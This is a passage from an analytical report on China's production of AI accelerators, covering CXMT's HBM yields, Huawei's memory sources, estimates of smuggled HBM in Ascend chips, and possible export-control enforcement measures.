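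Stacking is another difficulty. Korean memory makers stack their own dies, while CXMT relies partly on outside packaging houses. Patel and colleagues say JCET and Tongfu were building capacity to form the vertical connections and stack CXMT's dies, and Wang and colleagues say CXMT has worked closely with Tongfu for some time. CXMT is also spending 17.1 billion yuan on its own HBM packaging plant in Shanghai. Digitimes expected the plant to open by the end of 2025, but 장 reports that the opening has since been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of that year.

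Low die yields reduce CXMT's output more than stacking losses do in Wang and colleagues' model, although they call stacking "the major obstacle". In the model, CXMT loses 65% of its dies before stacking begins and 30% of its stacks afterwards. A better packaging plant could therefore raise output by at most 43%, while raising die yields to the 85% to 90% that is normal for a mature process of this kind would more than double it.

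Output should grow quickly in 2027 if CXMT keeps to the expected schedule. SemiAnalysis forecasts 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. With the same five-month delay, accelerators finished in 2027 could use about 6 million Chinese stacks at a 25% yield, or 10 million at 40%. China may reach roughly the 7 million stacks that AI Frontiers forecast, but a year later than forecast.

Demand for Korean memory may continue even if China makes more of its own. Wang and colleagues think Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it. Citing conversations with people in the industry, they say some designers already obtain HBM3 through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries. Their account came about five months before The Information's investigation of decoy processors, so it separately lends some support to the claim that smuggling continued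 into 2026.

### Who makes HiBL and HiZQ?

Huawei has not said who makes HiBL 1.0, the cheaper memory in the 950PR, or HiZQ 2.0, the faster memory in the 950DT.

CXMT is the most likely candidate for both. AI Frontiers suggested that CXMT might make most of Huawei's proprietary HBM, or that Huawei might make it with partners. Wang and colleagues write that Huawei and CXMT will have a custom HBM that does not follow the industry standard. Epoch AI points to the timing, since Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR early in 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but hardly any HBM, and scheduled the 950DT for late in the year, when CXMT would have more HBM.

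The planned volume of the 950PR is another reason to doubt that HiBL is conventional HBM. Huawei reportedly intended to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026. If each had eight 16 GB stacks, Huawei would need 6 million stacks, several times what Chinese companies could have made. Chinese LPDDR is available in much larger quantities.

HiZQ is probably real HBM, and it may come from a Chinese supplier. The cheaper version of Huawei's 950DT has 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB but the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Disabling one of the full version's four stacks would leave 108 GB and 3 TB/s. Epoch AI concludes that the cheaper version has four eight-layer stacks, while the full version has four twelve-layer ones. CXMT finds twelve-layer stacks much harder to make, so a Chinese supplier would explain why Huawei added the cheaper version.

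If HiZQ follows the industry standard, Huawei can put smuggled Korean HBM3E in a 950DT whenever Chinese memory runs short. If HiZQ has its own interface, Korean stacks won't fit, and Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled memory went into 80,000 950DTs must be wrong.

### The custom memory due in February 2027

Huawei is also working on a very different kind of HBM, which it will present on 16 February 2027 at ISSCC, the main international conference on chip circuits. The draft programme, published on 23 November, lists a paper by Huawei's Shenzhen team on a custom HBM with 4,096 data connections, its own memory controllers and five layers joined by hybrid bonding, according to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026).

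That is twice as many connections as HBM4 has and four times as many as HBM3E, so each one can run more slowly. To deliver 1 TB/s, they would each need to carry only about 2 gigabits per second, the speed of HBM2. HBM3E needs nearly 10 gigabits per second per connection to reach its peak. A wide interface could therefore let Huawei get modern bandwidth from DRAM that a Chinese factory already knows how to make. The paper's title does not give a speed, so the memory's bandwidth is unknown.

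Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper without solder, which allows far more connections in the same area. The drawback of the wafer-on-wafer method is that the manufacturer bonds entire wafers together before cutting them into stacks, so it can't pick out the good dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of five-layer stacks will have no bad die. At 70% the share falls to 17%, and at the 35% that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM dies it is about 0.5%. Spare circuits can make some faulty dies usable, but Huawei would still need much better wafers than CXMT seems to produce for HBM now. China does have experience with hybrid bonding, which the memory maker YMTC uses for its flash storage chips.

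*华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026) explains that ISSCC accepts only designs that their developers have built and measured in silicon. Huawei must therefore have working samples, but this doesn't show whether it can make them cheaply or in volume. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether this design is connected to the memory planned for Ascend chips.

Huawei probably does not plan to use the custom memory in the first 960DTs. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective 960DT customers to supply their own HBM. Customers can buy standard HBM from a broker, but nobody sells a 4,096-connection stack, and an accelerator designed for one type of memory could not use the other.

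### How much can mainland packaging lines handle?

CoWoS-class packaging is a more established business in China than HBM. JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and JCET founded as a joint venture, specialises in advanced packaging. Patel and colleagues say Huawei also wants to bring packaging, logic die production and memory production under its own control.

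If Huawei packaged its accelerators on the mainland, as the available accounts suggest, its past shipments indicate the minimum capacity of these lines. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025. At the 75% yield that industry sources gave CSIS, packaging companies would have had to start nearly 1.1 million packages that year, or about 90,000 a month.

The industry usually measures advanced packaging capacity in interposer wafers. The two logic dies and eight memory stacks of a 910C cover about 2,200 square millimetres, so a wafer probably has room for 15 to 20 interposers of that size. Huawei's 2025 production, including the smaller 910B, would have used roughly 4,000 to 5,000 wafers a month. Total mainland capacity must be higher than this estimate of Huawei's use, because other chip designers also need packaging.

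Chinese packages are small by TSMC's standards. Engineers measure large packages against the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 850 square millimetres. TSMC plans packages 5.5 times that size in 2026 and 14 times in 2028. The main silicon in a 910C covers about 2.6 times that area. The 950DT has smaller logic dies and half as many HBM stacks, so it covers only about 1.5 times. Huawei probably shrank the dies because SMIC can make small ones with fewer defects, but the smaller package should also be easier to assemble.

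### Is memory or packaging the tighter limit?

Memory limits Ascend production more tightly than packaging does. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei builds about 750,000 accelerators with HBM in 2026, slightly fewer than the 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis expected for 2025. Packaging lines that could handle the 2025 total should also be able to handle the 2026 total. The 950PR also needs packaging capacity, but its package is simpler if its memory is not HBM.

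Huawei's behaviour also suggests that memory is scarcer than packaging. It has asked customers to find memory, and there are no comparable reports about packaging. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would have to wait for HBM. They also note that China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls during trade talks but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. This is weaker evidence than unused dies would be, because China may have asked for what it thought it could get.

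Huawei could make 20% more accelerators from the same number of HBM stacks if packaging yield rose from 75% to 90%.

Packaging could become a more serious limit as Huawei's designs grow. Huawei plans to reach four times the performance of the Ascend 950 with the 970 in 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, so a single bad connection would ruin more silicon and memory.

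## How much of Ascend output depends on these channels?

Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimate of where the memory in Huawei's accelerators comes from. Its median estimate is that Huawei will build 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice the 800,000 it built in 2025. It estimates that about 5% of the 2026 Ascends will use HBM smuggled that year, and that about a third will use foreign HBM that was either stockpiled or smuggled. The foreign share was close to 100% in 2025, because the model allocates foreign stacks to all of that year's Ascends.

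### How Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million

Epoch AI thinks a shortage of HBM limits Huawei more than any shortage of logic dies or packaging, so it mostly estimates chip output from memory supply. It estimates how much HBM each source can provide, matches that source to an Ascend chip that could use it, and calculates how many chips that memory can supply after packaging losses.

The exception is the 950PR, which makes up half the total at 750,000 units. Epoch AI took that number from a press report of Huawei's plans. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, carried the same figure in March and attributed it to two insiders, who expected mass production to begin in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. The figure was therefore a target for a chip that Huawei had hardly begun to make.

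The next 430,000 units are 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, or 10.4 million. At a packaging yield of 80%, the 300,000 910Bs that Huawei built in late 2024 and 2025 used 1.5 million stacks, and the 610,000 910Cs it built in 2025 used 6.1 million. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at ten stacks each.

In Epoch AI's model, the other 150,000 910Cs use older stacks that Huawei still had because it built chips with smuggled memory in 2025. The calculation is the same whichever generation of memory the smugglers brought in.

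Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to supply 240,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs and HBM smuggled in 2026 to supply another 80,000. It estimates smuggling in both years from the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday. It treats revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled HBM, converts that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei.

### Four ways to measure dependence

The Ascend models differ so much in performance and price that a share of units can be misleading, so the table also breaks down Epoch AI's total by computing power, memory bandwidth and sales value.

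| Memory source | Accelerators | Units | Computing power | Bandwidth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory | 750,000 950PRs | 50% | 43% | 31% | 32% |
| Stockpile, including stacks saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 910Cs | 29% | 39% | 36% | 25% |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 950DTs | 16% | 14% | 25% | 32% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 950DTs | 5% | 5% | 8% | 11% |

Computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, one being the rated performance of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total at 880,000. A 950 chip counts as about half an H100, which implies roughly 0.8 for each 910C. The 910C is older but rated higher because it has much larger logic dies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also cites Huawei's roadmap as showing that its new chip for 2026 would be less powerful than its best existing chip.

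The values use prices Reuters reported in September 2026. They probably overstate the 950DT's share, because the reported price seems to be for the 144 GB version, while Epoch AI assumes the 96 GB version.

Foreign HBM goes into 34% of all Ascend accelerators and 68% of those that use HBM. These accelerators provide about 43% of total computing power and a similar share of bandwidth. Chinese companies bought most of this memory before the ban. Memory smuggled over 2025 and 2026 goes into 230,000 accelerators, or 15% of the total, and a quarter of the 950DTs use smuggled memory.

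### The weakness of the smuggling estimate

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative" and tells readers to treat it as a scenario. Working backwards from the estimate gives an implied value for the smuggled memory. The 80,000 950DTs would need 9.6 million gigabytes, allowing for packaging losses. If that is 80% of what smugglers delivered, they delivered 12 million gigabytes in total, worth $180 million at $15 per gigabyte. The same calculation for the 150,000 910Cs gives $450 million in 2025.

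The 2025 figure may count some memory twice. CoAsia's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was about $219 million higher than a year earlier, and Faraday's revenue in the first two quarters was about $184 million above its level at the end of 2024. Together, these increases come to about $400 million, close to the $450 million that Epoch AI's estimate implies. Epoch AI describes both companies as Samsung distributors, but in SemiAnalysis's account the same memory passed through both. It is unclear from the notes to the model whether Epoch AI added the two companies' revenue. If it did, the true number of 910Cs could be half as large or less. At the same price per gigabyte, Faraday's costs alone would cover memory for about 60,000 910Cs, even if Huawei got all of it.

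The 2026 figure of 80,000 could be too high, because some of the excess revenue behind it may reflect rising prices rather than sales of high-bandwidth memory. Faraday's revenue had fallen below its old level by the first quarter, so any excess must have come mainly from CoAsia, which sells ordinary Samsung memory, and memory prices rose sharply that year. The figure could also be too low, because purchases by the smuggler whom The Information described may not appear in either company's accounts.

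The number of stacks also depends on price. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360. If the exporter charged closer to $1,000, which is plausible for HBM3E outside China in 2026, $180 million would buy only 180,000 stacks, and Huawei's share would be enough for about 29,000 950DTs.

### From 80,000 accelerators to stacks

Each 96 GB 950DT has four stacks, so 80,000 working accelerators contain 320,000 stacks. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei needs 400,000 intact stacks to build that many accelerators. Smugglers have to buy more than that because some stacks break. The survival rates for stacks below are assumptions.

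| Stacks that survive removal | Purchases needed for Huawei | Purchases for all Chinese buyers, if Huawei gets 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| 75% | 533,000 | 667,000 |
| 50% | 800,000 | 1 million |
| 25% | 1.6 million | 2 million |

Epoch AI's notes don't account for breakage. The model starts from money spent, so breakage would reduce the number of accelerators. If half the stacks broke, the same $180 million would support 40,000 950DTs.

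Even the larger purchases would be a very small share of the world's HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of world output in 2026 and has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers provide to Huawei. On those assumptions, Chinese makers supply Huawei with about 0.7% of the world total, and the smuggled HBM in 80,000 accelerators is a third of that, or roughly 0.24%. Samsung and SK Hynix would not notice a diversion of that size in their total sales, so they would have to look at individual customers to find it.

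At the $4,000 a stack that the Shenzhen broker quoted, Huawei or its customers would pay $1.6 billion for 400,000 intact stacks.

### Why SemiAnalysis expected a collapse

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that, without smuggling, Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 Ascends that year to between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They attributed nearly all of the drop to a shortage of memory. They estimated that with enough HBM for every available logic die, Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

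Although Epoch AI's total is five to six times as high, the two forecasts nearly agree on how many chips will be made with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects less of this memory, but each 950DT uses four stacks, half as many as the 910C. The difference in the totals comes from the 750,000 950PRs, the 430,000 910Cs and the 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory.

Patel and colleagues had dismissed accelerators with slower memory because LPDDR and graphics memory are "not suitable" for leading language models with modern training methods or for serving models at large scale. Their objection still holds for decode, but Huawei avoided much of it by splitting the work between the 950PR and the 950DT, which it announced later that month.

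The forecasts also differ on when the stockpile runs out. Patel and colleagues expected China to use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects this to happen during 2026. They may differ partly because they count different chips as having used the 13 million stacks. Epoch AI subtracts only the stacks used in production from late 2024 onwards. If the stockpile also supplied the rest of the 507,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024, and all of those were 910Bs, Huawei would have entered 2026 with only about 600,000 stacks, enough for 60,000 910Cs.

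### What Huawei has shipped so far

The first count of shipments for 2026 supports the higher forecast. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of the year, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to a report by the market research firm IDC that Reuters covered and 凤凰网 relayed in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The first-half total is about twice what SemiAnalysis had forecast for the whole year without smuggling.

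To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship another 928,000 in the second half, which is plausible if the 950PR arrived on schedule. Based on IDC's count and Epoch AI's estimate, the first half of 2025 provided roughly 40% of that year's total. The same pattern in 2026 would give between 1.3 and 1.5 million. Epoch AI also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, though this too was a plan.

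The mix of chips fits Epoch AI's model less well. If few 950PRs shipped before July, most of the 572,000 must have been older chips, but Epoch AI allows for only 430,000 910Cs in the entire year. Building 572,000 910Cs would take 5.7 million HBM stacks, twice the model's stockpile at the start of 2026. 凤凰网 doesn't break the shipments down by chip. Some may have been 910Bs, which need half as much memory, or accelerators built in 2025. IDC may also have counted cheaper cards without HBM.

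Huawei may also have had more memory left than Epoch AI estimates. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story citing unnamed people, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, half of Epoch AI's figure. Huawei would then have used 3.1 million fewer stacks in 2025 than Epoch AI estimates and had 5.9 million left, enough to make 590,000 910Cs, almost the planned number, without any smuggled memory.

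The same people said Huawei would make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That does not support Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million accelerators, because each 910C has two logic dies. 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, and the whole plan was for about a million accelerators at most.

### How firm is the one-third share?

The stockpile left for 2026 is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either one changes it a great deal. If Chinese companies had stockpiled 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, Huawei's remaining stock would fall from 2.8 million to 400,000. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in Epoch AI's model.

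| Assumption | 910Cs | 950DTs | All Ascends | Foreign HBM, share of all units | Foreign HBM, share of units with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median | 430,000 | 320,000 | 1.50 million | 34% | 68% |
| Stockpile of 10 million stacks | 190,000 | 320,000 | 1.26 million | 21% | 53% |
| 300,000 910Cs built in 2025, as Bloomberg's figures imply | 740,000 | 320,000 | 1.81 million | 45% | 77% |
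| Chinese HBM for only 112,000 950DTs | 430,000 | 192,000 | 1.37 million | 37% | 82% |
| No smuggling in 2025 or 2026 | 280,000 | 240,000 | 1.27 million | 22% | 54% |

In every row, more than half of the Ascends with HBM depend on foreign memory. The fourth row is probably closer to the truth than Epoch AI's median for Chinese HBM, because CXMT seems to have started mass production of HBM3E late in the year. If the fourth row is right, smuggled memory would go into 42% of the 950DTs, unless Huawei's own interface is incompatible with standard stacks.

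IDC's figures also raise doubts about the assumption that Huawei received 80% of the foreign memory. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) puts Huawei's share of the whole Chinese market at 28%, and 凤凰网 lists four other Chinese suppliers with a combined 19%. Huawei therefore shipped about 60% of the accelerators from these five companies. Unit shares are a poor guide to memory use, since some rivals' chips may use less, but if Huawei had received only 60% of the stockpile, it would have had almost nothing left by the end of 2025.

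### What if smuggling is several times larger?

Huawei could use far more smuggled HBM than Epoch AI assumes. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity for millions of Ascend dies a year, so more memory should mean more accelerators. The table below multiplies the 2026 flow and adds the resulting 950DTs to the total.

| Smuggling compared with Epoch AI's estimate | 950DTs on smuggled HBM | Share of all Ascends | Share of 950DTs | Intact stacks needed | Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's |
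|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 80,000 | 5% | 25% | 0.4 million | 3.8% |
| 3 times | 240,000 | 14% | 50% | 1.2 million | 4.2% |
| 5 times | 400,000 | 22% | 63% | 2 million | 4.5% |
| 10 times | 800,000 | 36% | 77% | 4 million | 5.4% |

If smuggling were three times the estimate, it would supply memory for as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to supply. This would matter a great deal to Huawei but hardly change its position against Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei builds about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the performance. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the total computing power of Huawei's chips reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

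A flow ten times as large is hard to believe, because buyers would have to spend $16 billion at the broker's price and smugglers would have to divert more than 2% of the world's HBM from customers who could buy it openly.

### Why ten times the memory is not enough in 2028

Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it, its output would rise to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's.

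In the model, Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable HBM by 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times that domestic supply, it would have as much HBM as Nvidia. But Nvidia's chips would have about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so Huawei would still produce only about a ninth as much total computing power. In 2026 the memory shortage is the larger handicap, because Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers but only 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte.

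Epoch AI itself calls such a flow implausible because it would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. The quantity is just as unrealistic. If Nvidia uses 44% of the world's HBM in 2028, as the model assumes, Huawei's domestic supply is about 4%, and smugglers would have to divert about 40% of world output.

The 11% result also depends on using computing power as the measure. In the 2028 forecast, Nvidia has only 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte of memory as Huawei, so with equal memory Huawei would ship about a third as much total bandwidth. For decode, which is limited by bandwidth, a third would be a much more serious challenge than 11%.

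These comparisons use peak specifications. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably further behind because its software is less mature. Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more chips into one system, but there is little evidence from production use of how well that works. The Council on Foreign Relations used public roadmaps to reach a similar view of the chips themselves. It estimated that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projected that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI uses some of the same roadmaps, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

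### Small quantities in the best chips

Smuggled HBM could matter more than its 5% share suggests, because it goes into the chips that Huawei has the most trouble making. Huawei can make more Ascend chips with extra LPDDR, but LPDDR can't make up for missing HBM in decode and training.

Eighty thousand accelerators would fill almost ten of Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, which each connect up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI says that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, so one buyer could run a major training project on this small part of Huawei's yearly output.

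Buyers are waiting for Huawei's chips. *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, published by The Information, cites two people as saying that Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors to expect the first Huawei training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. The 950DT was due that quarter. Epoch AI had assumed that the chip would cost around $20,000, which would give it as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the price Reuters reported in September, it offers about half as much, but Huawei still expects to sell it.

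This argument is convincing for Huawei's product range but weaker for China's total supply of computing power. The 80,000 950DTs are equal to about 40,000 H100s, compared with 660,000 in Epoch AI's separate estimate of finished accelerators smuggled by the end of 2025. That estimate is somewhat higher than those of ChinaTalk and CNAS, an American think tank, but the ranges overlap. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. A Chinese AI company that wants computing power quickly gains more from either source than from smuggled memory.

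Huawei will probably depend more on smuggling in 2027. The stockpile that supports 430,000 of its 2026 accelerators will be gone, and the 960DT, which Stan says will run largely on Korean memory, needs three times as much memory as a 96 GB 950DT. The 400,000 smuggled stacks in Epoch AI's 2026 scenario would be enough for 80,000 950DTs but only about 27,000 960DTs. To build 240,000 960DTs, Huawei would need 3.6 million stacks, nine times as many.

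## What is being done to close the channels?

The United States has prosecuted several smugglers of finished Nvidia accelerators. But as of early December 2026, neither the United States nor South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore appears to have announced a prosecution, fine, seizure or Entity List addition that concerns HBM itself. A small customs case reported in the Korean or Chinese press could have escaped wider notice.

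The most closely related enforcement actions involved components other than HBM. BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List after logic dies that TSMC had made for the company turned up in Huawei's chips, and the chips that Hong Kong customs found in a car in July were far too cheap to be HBM. In February 2026, about a year after the alleged shipments through Taiwan, AI Frontiers was still urging BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules.

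The enforcement record on accelerators is very different. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

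Investigators may be working on HBM cases that they have not made public. Hsu's exports began in October 2024, but the Justice Department did not announce the case until December 2025. A similar delay could explain why no investigation into the decoy processors of 2026 has been announced. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of an announcement about the Taiwanese shipments of early 2025.

### Why smugglers are hard to catch

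False paperwork helped prosecutors in the accelerator case. According to one complaint, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called "SANDKYAN", and shipping documents described the goods as generic computer parts. An exporter who uses a decoy processor may not need false paperwork. If the package qualifies for the co-packaged exclusion, the exporter can truthfully declare a weak processor, and a customs officer who checks the declaration will find nothing wrong.

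The accelerators also passed through the United States, where federal agents could seize them. HBM on the reported 2026 route doesn't enter the country. BIS has few staff abroad and depends on local authorities, who enforce their own laws, and Hong Kong doesn't enforce American export controls.

An HBM3E stack is about 11 millimetres on each side and less than a millimetre thick. In Epoch AI's smuggling scenario for 2026, Huawei would need 400,000 intact stacks, which have a total volume of about 35 litres, roughly that of one carry-on suitcase. Mounted four to a package, with each package 50 millimetres square and 3 millimetres thick, they would take up about 750 litres before trays and padding, and two car boots could hold most of them.

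Memory makers could identify a suspicious customer more easily than customs officers could find an illicit shipment, but the makers often sell through distributors and may not know who places the final order.

Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that favours a hard line on China, complains in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* that the US spent only $122 million on enforcing export controls in 2025. That money had to cover every controlled product, while a single accelerator case involved an alleged $2.5 billion in goods.

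### Controlling memory inside packages

The most direct remedy would be to require a licence for HBM in any package bound for China. BIS could do this by deleting the co-packaged exclusion and exempting only accelerators that already need a licence under the processor controls. Exporters could then no longer change the memory's classification by packaging it with a cheap processor.

The measure would burden lawful low-performance products that use HBM, because each would need a licence for export to China. There are probably few such products, but the first product with HBM was a graphics card for video games, and Intel has sold ordinary server processors with it.

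BIS could avoid restricting most legitimate chips by dividing a chip's processing score by its memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 scores nearly 16,000 and has 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth, for a ratio of about 3.3. A decoy that scores just under 1,600 and carries four HBM3E stacks has a ratio of about 0.3. A minimum ratio of 1 would separate the two. A smuggler could raise a decoy's ratio by using fewer stacks or a stronger processor, but a much stronger processor would come under the controls on AI chips.

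Congress is considering a different test. As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require a licence to send China any data-centre chip with total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, regardless of its processing power. The table applies that limit to the peak bandwidth of commercial HBM.

| Memory | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most stacks below the limit | Their total bandwidth (GB/s) |
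|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 461 | 3 | 1,383 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 1 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 1 | 1,254 |

Smugglers could get around the limit by putting one HBM3E stack in each package. If packaging costs $50, using one stack per package instead of four adds less than $40 to the cost of each stack, plus the price of more decoy dies, which is small compared with the $4,000 a stack sells for.

The bill also exempts central processing units and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. A smuggler could advertise the decoy as an industrial controller and ship as many HBM stacks with it as before. Lawful sellers would have less room to adapt. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, for example, uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, but its bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, so a version marketed for data centres would exceed the limit.

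### Checks by packaging houses and distributors

AI Frontiers recommends that BIS send "red flag" warnings to chipmakers, packaging houses and other vendors, telling them to watch for HBM that is easy to remove after export. BIS could do this quickly because the warnings require no new law. A packaging house that had received the warning would find it harder to claim ignorance if a customer asked for low-temperature solder and no resin.

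Some legitimate customers use low-temperature solder to keep large packages from warping, so packaging houses that treated it as a warning sign would have to investigate a few innocent orders. Smugglers could avoid detection by ordering normal packages and accepting more broken memory stacks, since at current prices they can afford to lose many. Expensive memory packaged with a nearly useless processor would be a better warning sign, because the scheme depends on that combination.

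Memory makers or BIS could also set conditions on resale, for example by requiring distributors to identify the final user before they sell any HBM. The existing licence exception for HBM excludes distributors. Barring them from all HBM sales would hurt small chip designers that memory makers don't serve directly. Requiring them to check customers would be milder, but would still burden a company like CoAsia, whose gross margin was below 3% in 2024.

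A resale condition works only if it also covers the finished package containing the memory. The smuggler in the 2026 reports owns the design firm, so he could truthfully tell a distributor that his own company would use the stacks. Counting stacks at the packaging house, as the licence exception requires, would not expose him either, because every stack would be in its package when the package left. To catch him, someone would have to check who bought the packages and whether they were ever used as processors.

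Investigators could use serial numbers to trace smuggled memory. They could buy a stack from a Shenzhen broker for about $4,000, read its electronic identification record and ask Samsung or SK Hynix who bought it first. The expense would be modest if the memory makers already keep sales records by serial number. A smuggler could defeat the search by buying through a series of short-lived companies, though opening a new account each time would slow the trade.

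*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes another bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The bill would not do this for HBM. An accelerator in a data centre can report its location through software, but a loose memory stack can't. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States", but Korean HBM on the reported route never enters the United States.

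### Rewards and investigators

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would reward people who report export violations. AI Frontiers supports anonymous reporting and large rewards funded by the resulting penalties. Rewards could work well against the decoy trade, because engineers at the design firm and the packaging house can see that the product makes no commercial sense. The smuggler who spoke to The Information already feared that his competitors would attract attention.

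Penalties would pay for the rewards, so the direct cost to taxpayers would be low, but BIS would need people to sort good tips from bad ones. The scheme would work better against companies the US can fine, such as a large packaging company that depends on American customers and equipment. The US may never collect anything from a small Hong Kong trader, and an informant who expects no reward has less reason to take the risk. Smugglers could also divide the work so that few employees understand the whole operation.

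AI Frontiers also asks Congress to give BIS the $303 million in the president's budget request, which is 60%, or about $114 million, more than its existing budget. By the earlier price comparison, Chinese buyers would pay roughly $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion above the world price for 400,000 stacks, so the smuggling trade could have about ten times as much money available as BIS would gain for all its work. More staff would still help, especially in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, but smugglers could move their packaging to countries that BIS visits less often.

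### Limiting China's own production

Controls on HBM-making equipment would slow China's production of its own HBM, which would make smuggled memory more valuable without stopping the smuggling. Supporters of these controls want to limit the supply of smuggled and Chinese-made HBM at the same time.

AI Frontiers proposes adding CXMT to the Entity List. CXMT is currently on a narrower list that only stops the US Department of War from doing business with it. AI Frontiers attributes this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. It also proposes controls on tools for hybrid bonding, for measuring the alignment of stacked dies and for cutting wafers with plasma, and a ban by the Netherlands on servicing any of the lithography machines that ASML, a Dutch company, has sold to China.

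CXMT prepared to be added to the US Entity List, but it never was. Patel and colleagues say it stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy leading equipment for making through-silicon vias from Japan. An analysis cited by AI Frontiers estimates that CXMT has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027. New controls would therefore take a year or more to have much effect.

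The MATCH Act, the third export bill before Congress, would go further than a listing. It would restrict exports, servicing and technical support for every CXMT factory, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the restrictions would also cover spare parts, but that an amendment narrowed the separate countrywide ban to one type of lithography machine.

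According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, Chinese companies could evade controls by buying equipment through older, unlisted factories and then putting it to other uses within the group. The MATCH Act would also address this older method by treating a company's factories, owners and affiliates together. But the five companies that Tom's Hardware says the bill names don't include JCET or Tongfu, the packaging firms that are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory. Patel and colleagues warn that CXMT can outsource critical steps, so controls have to cover the whole country.

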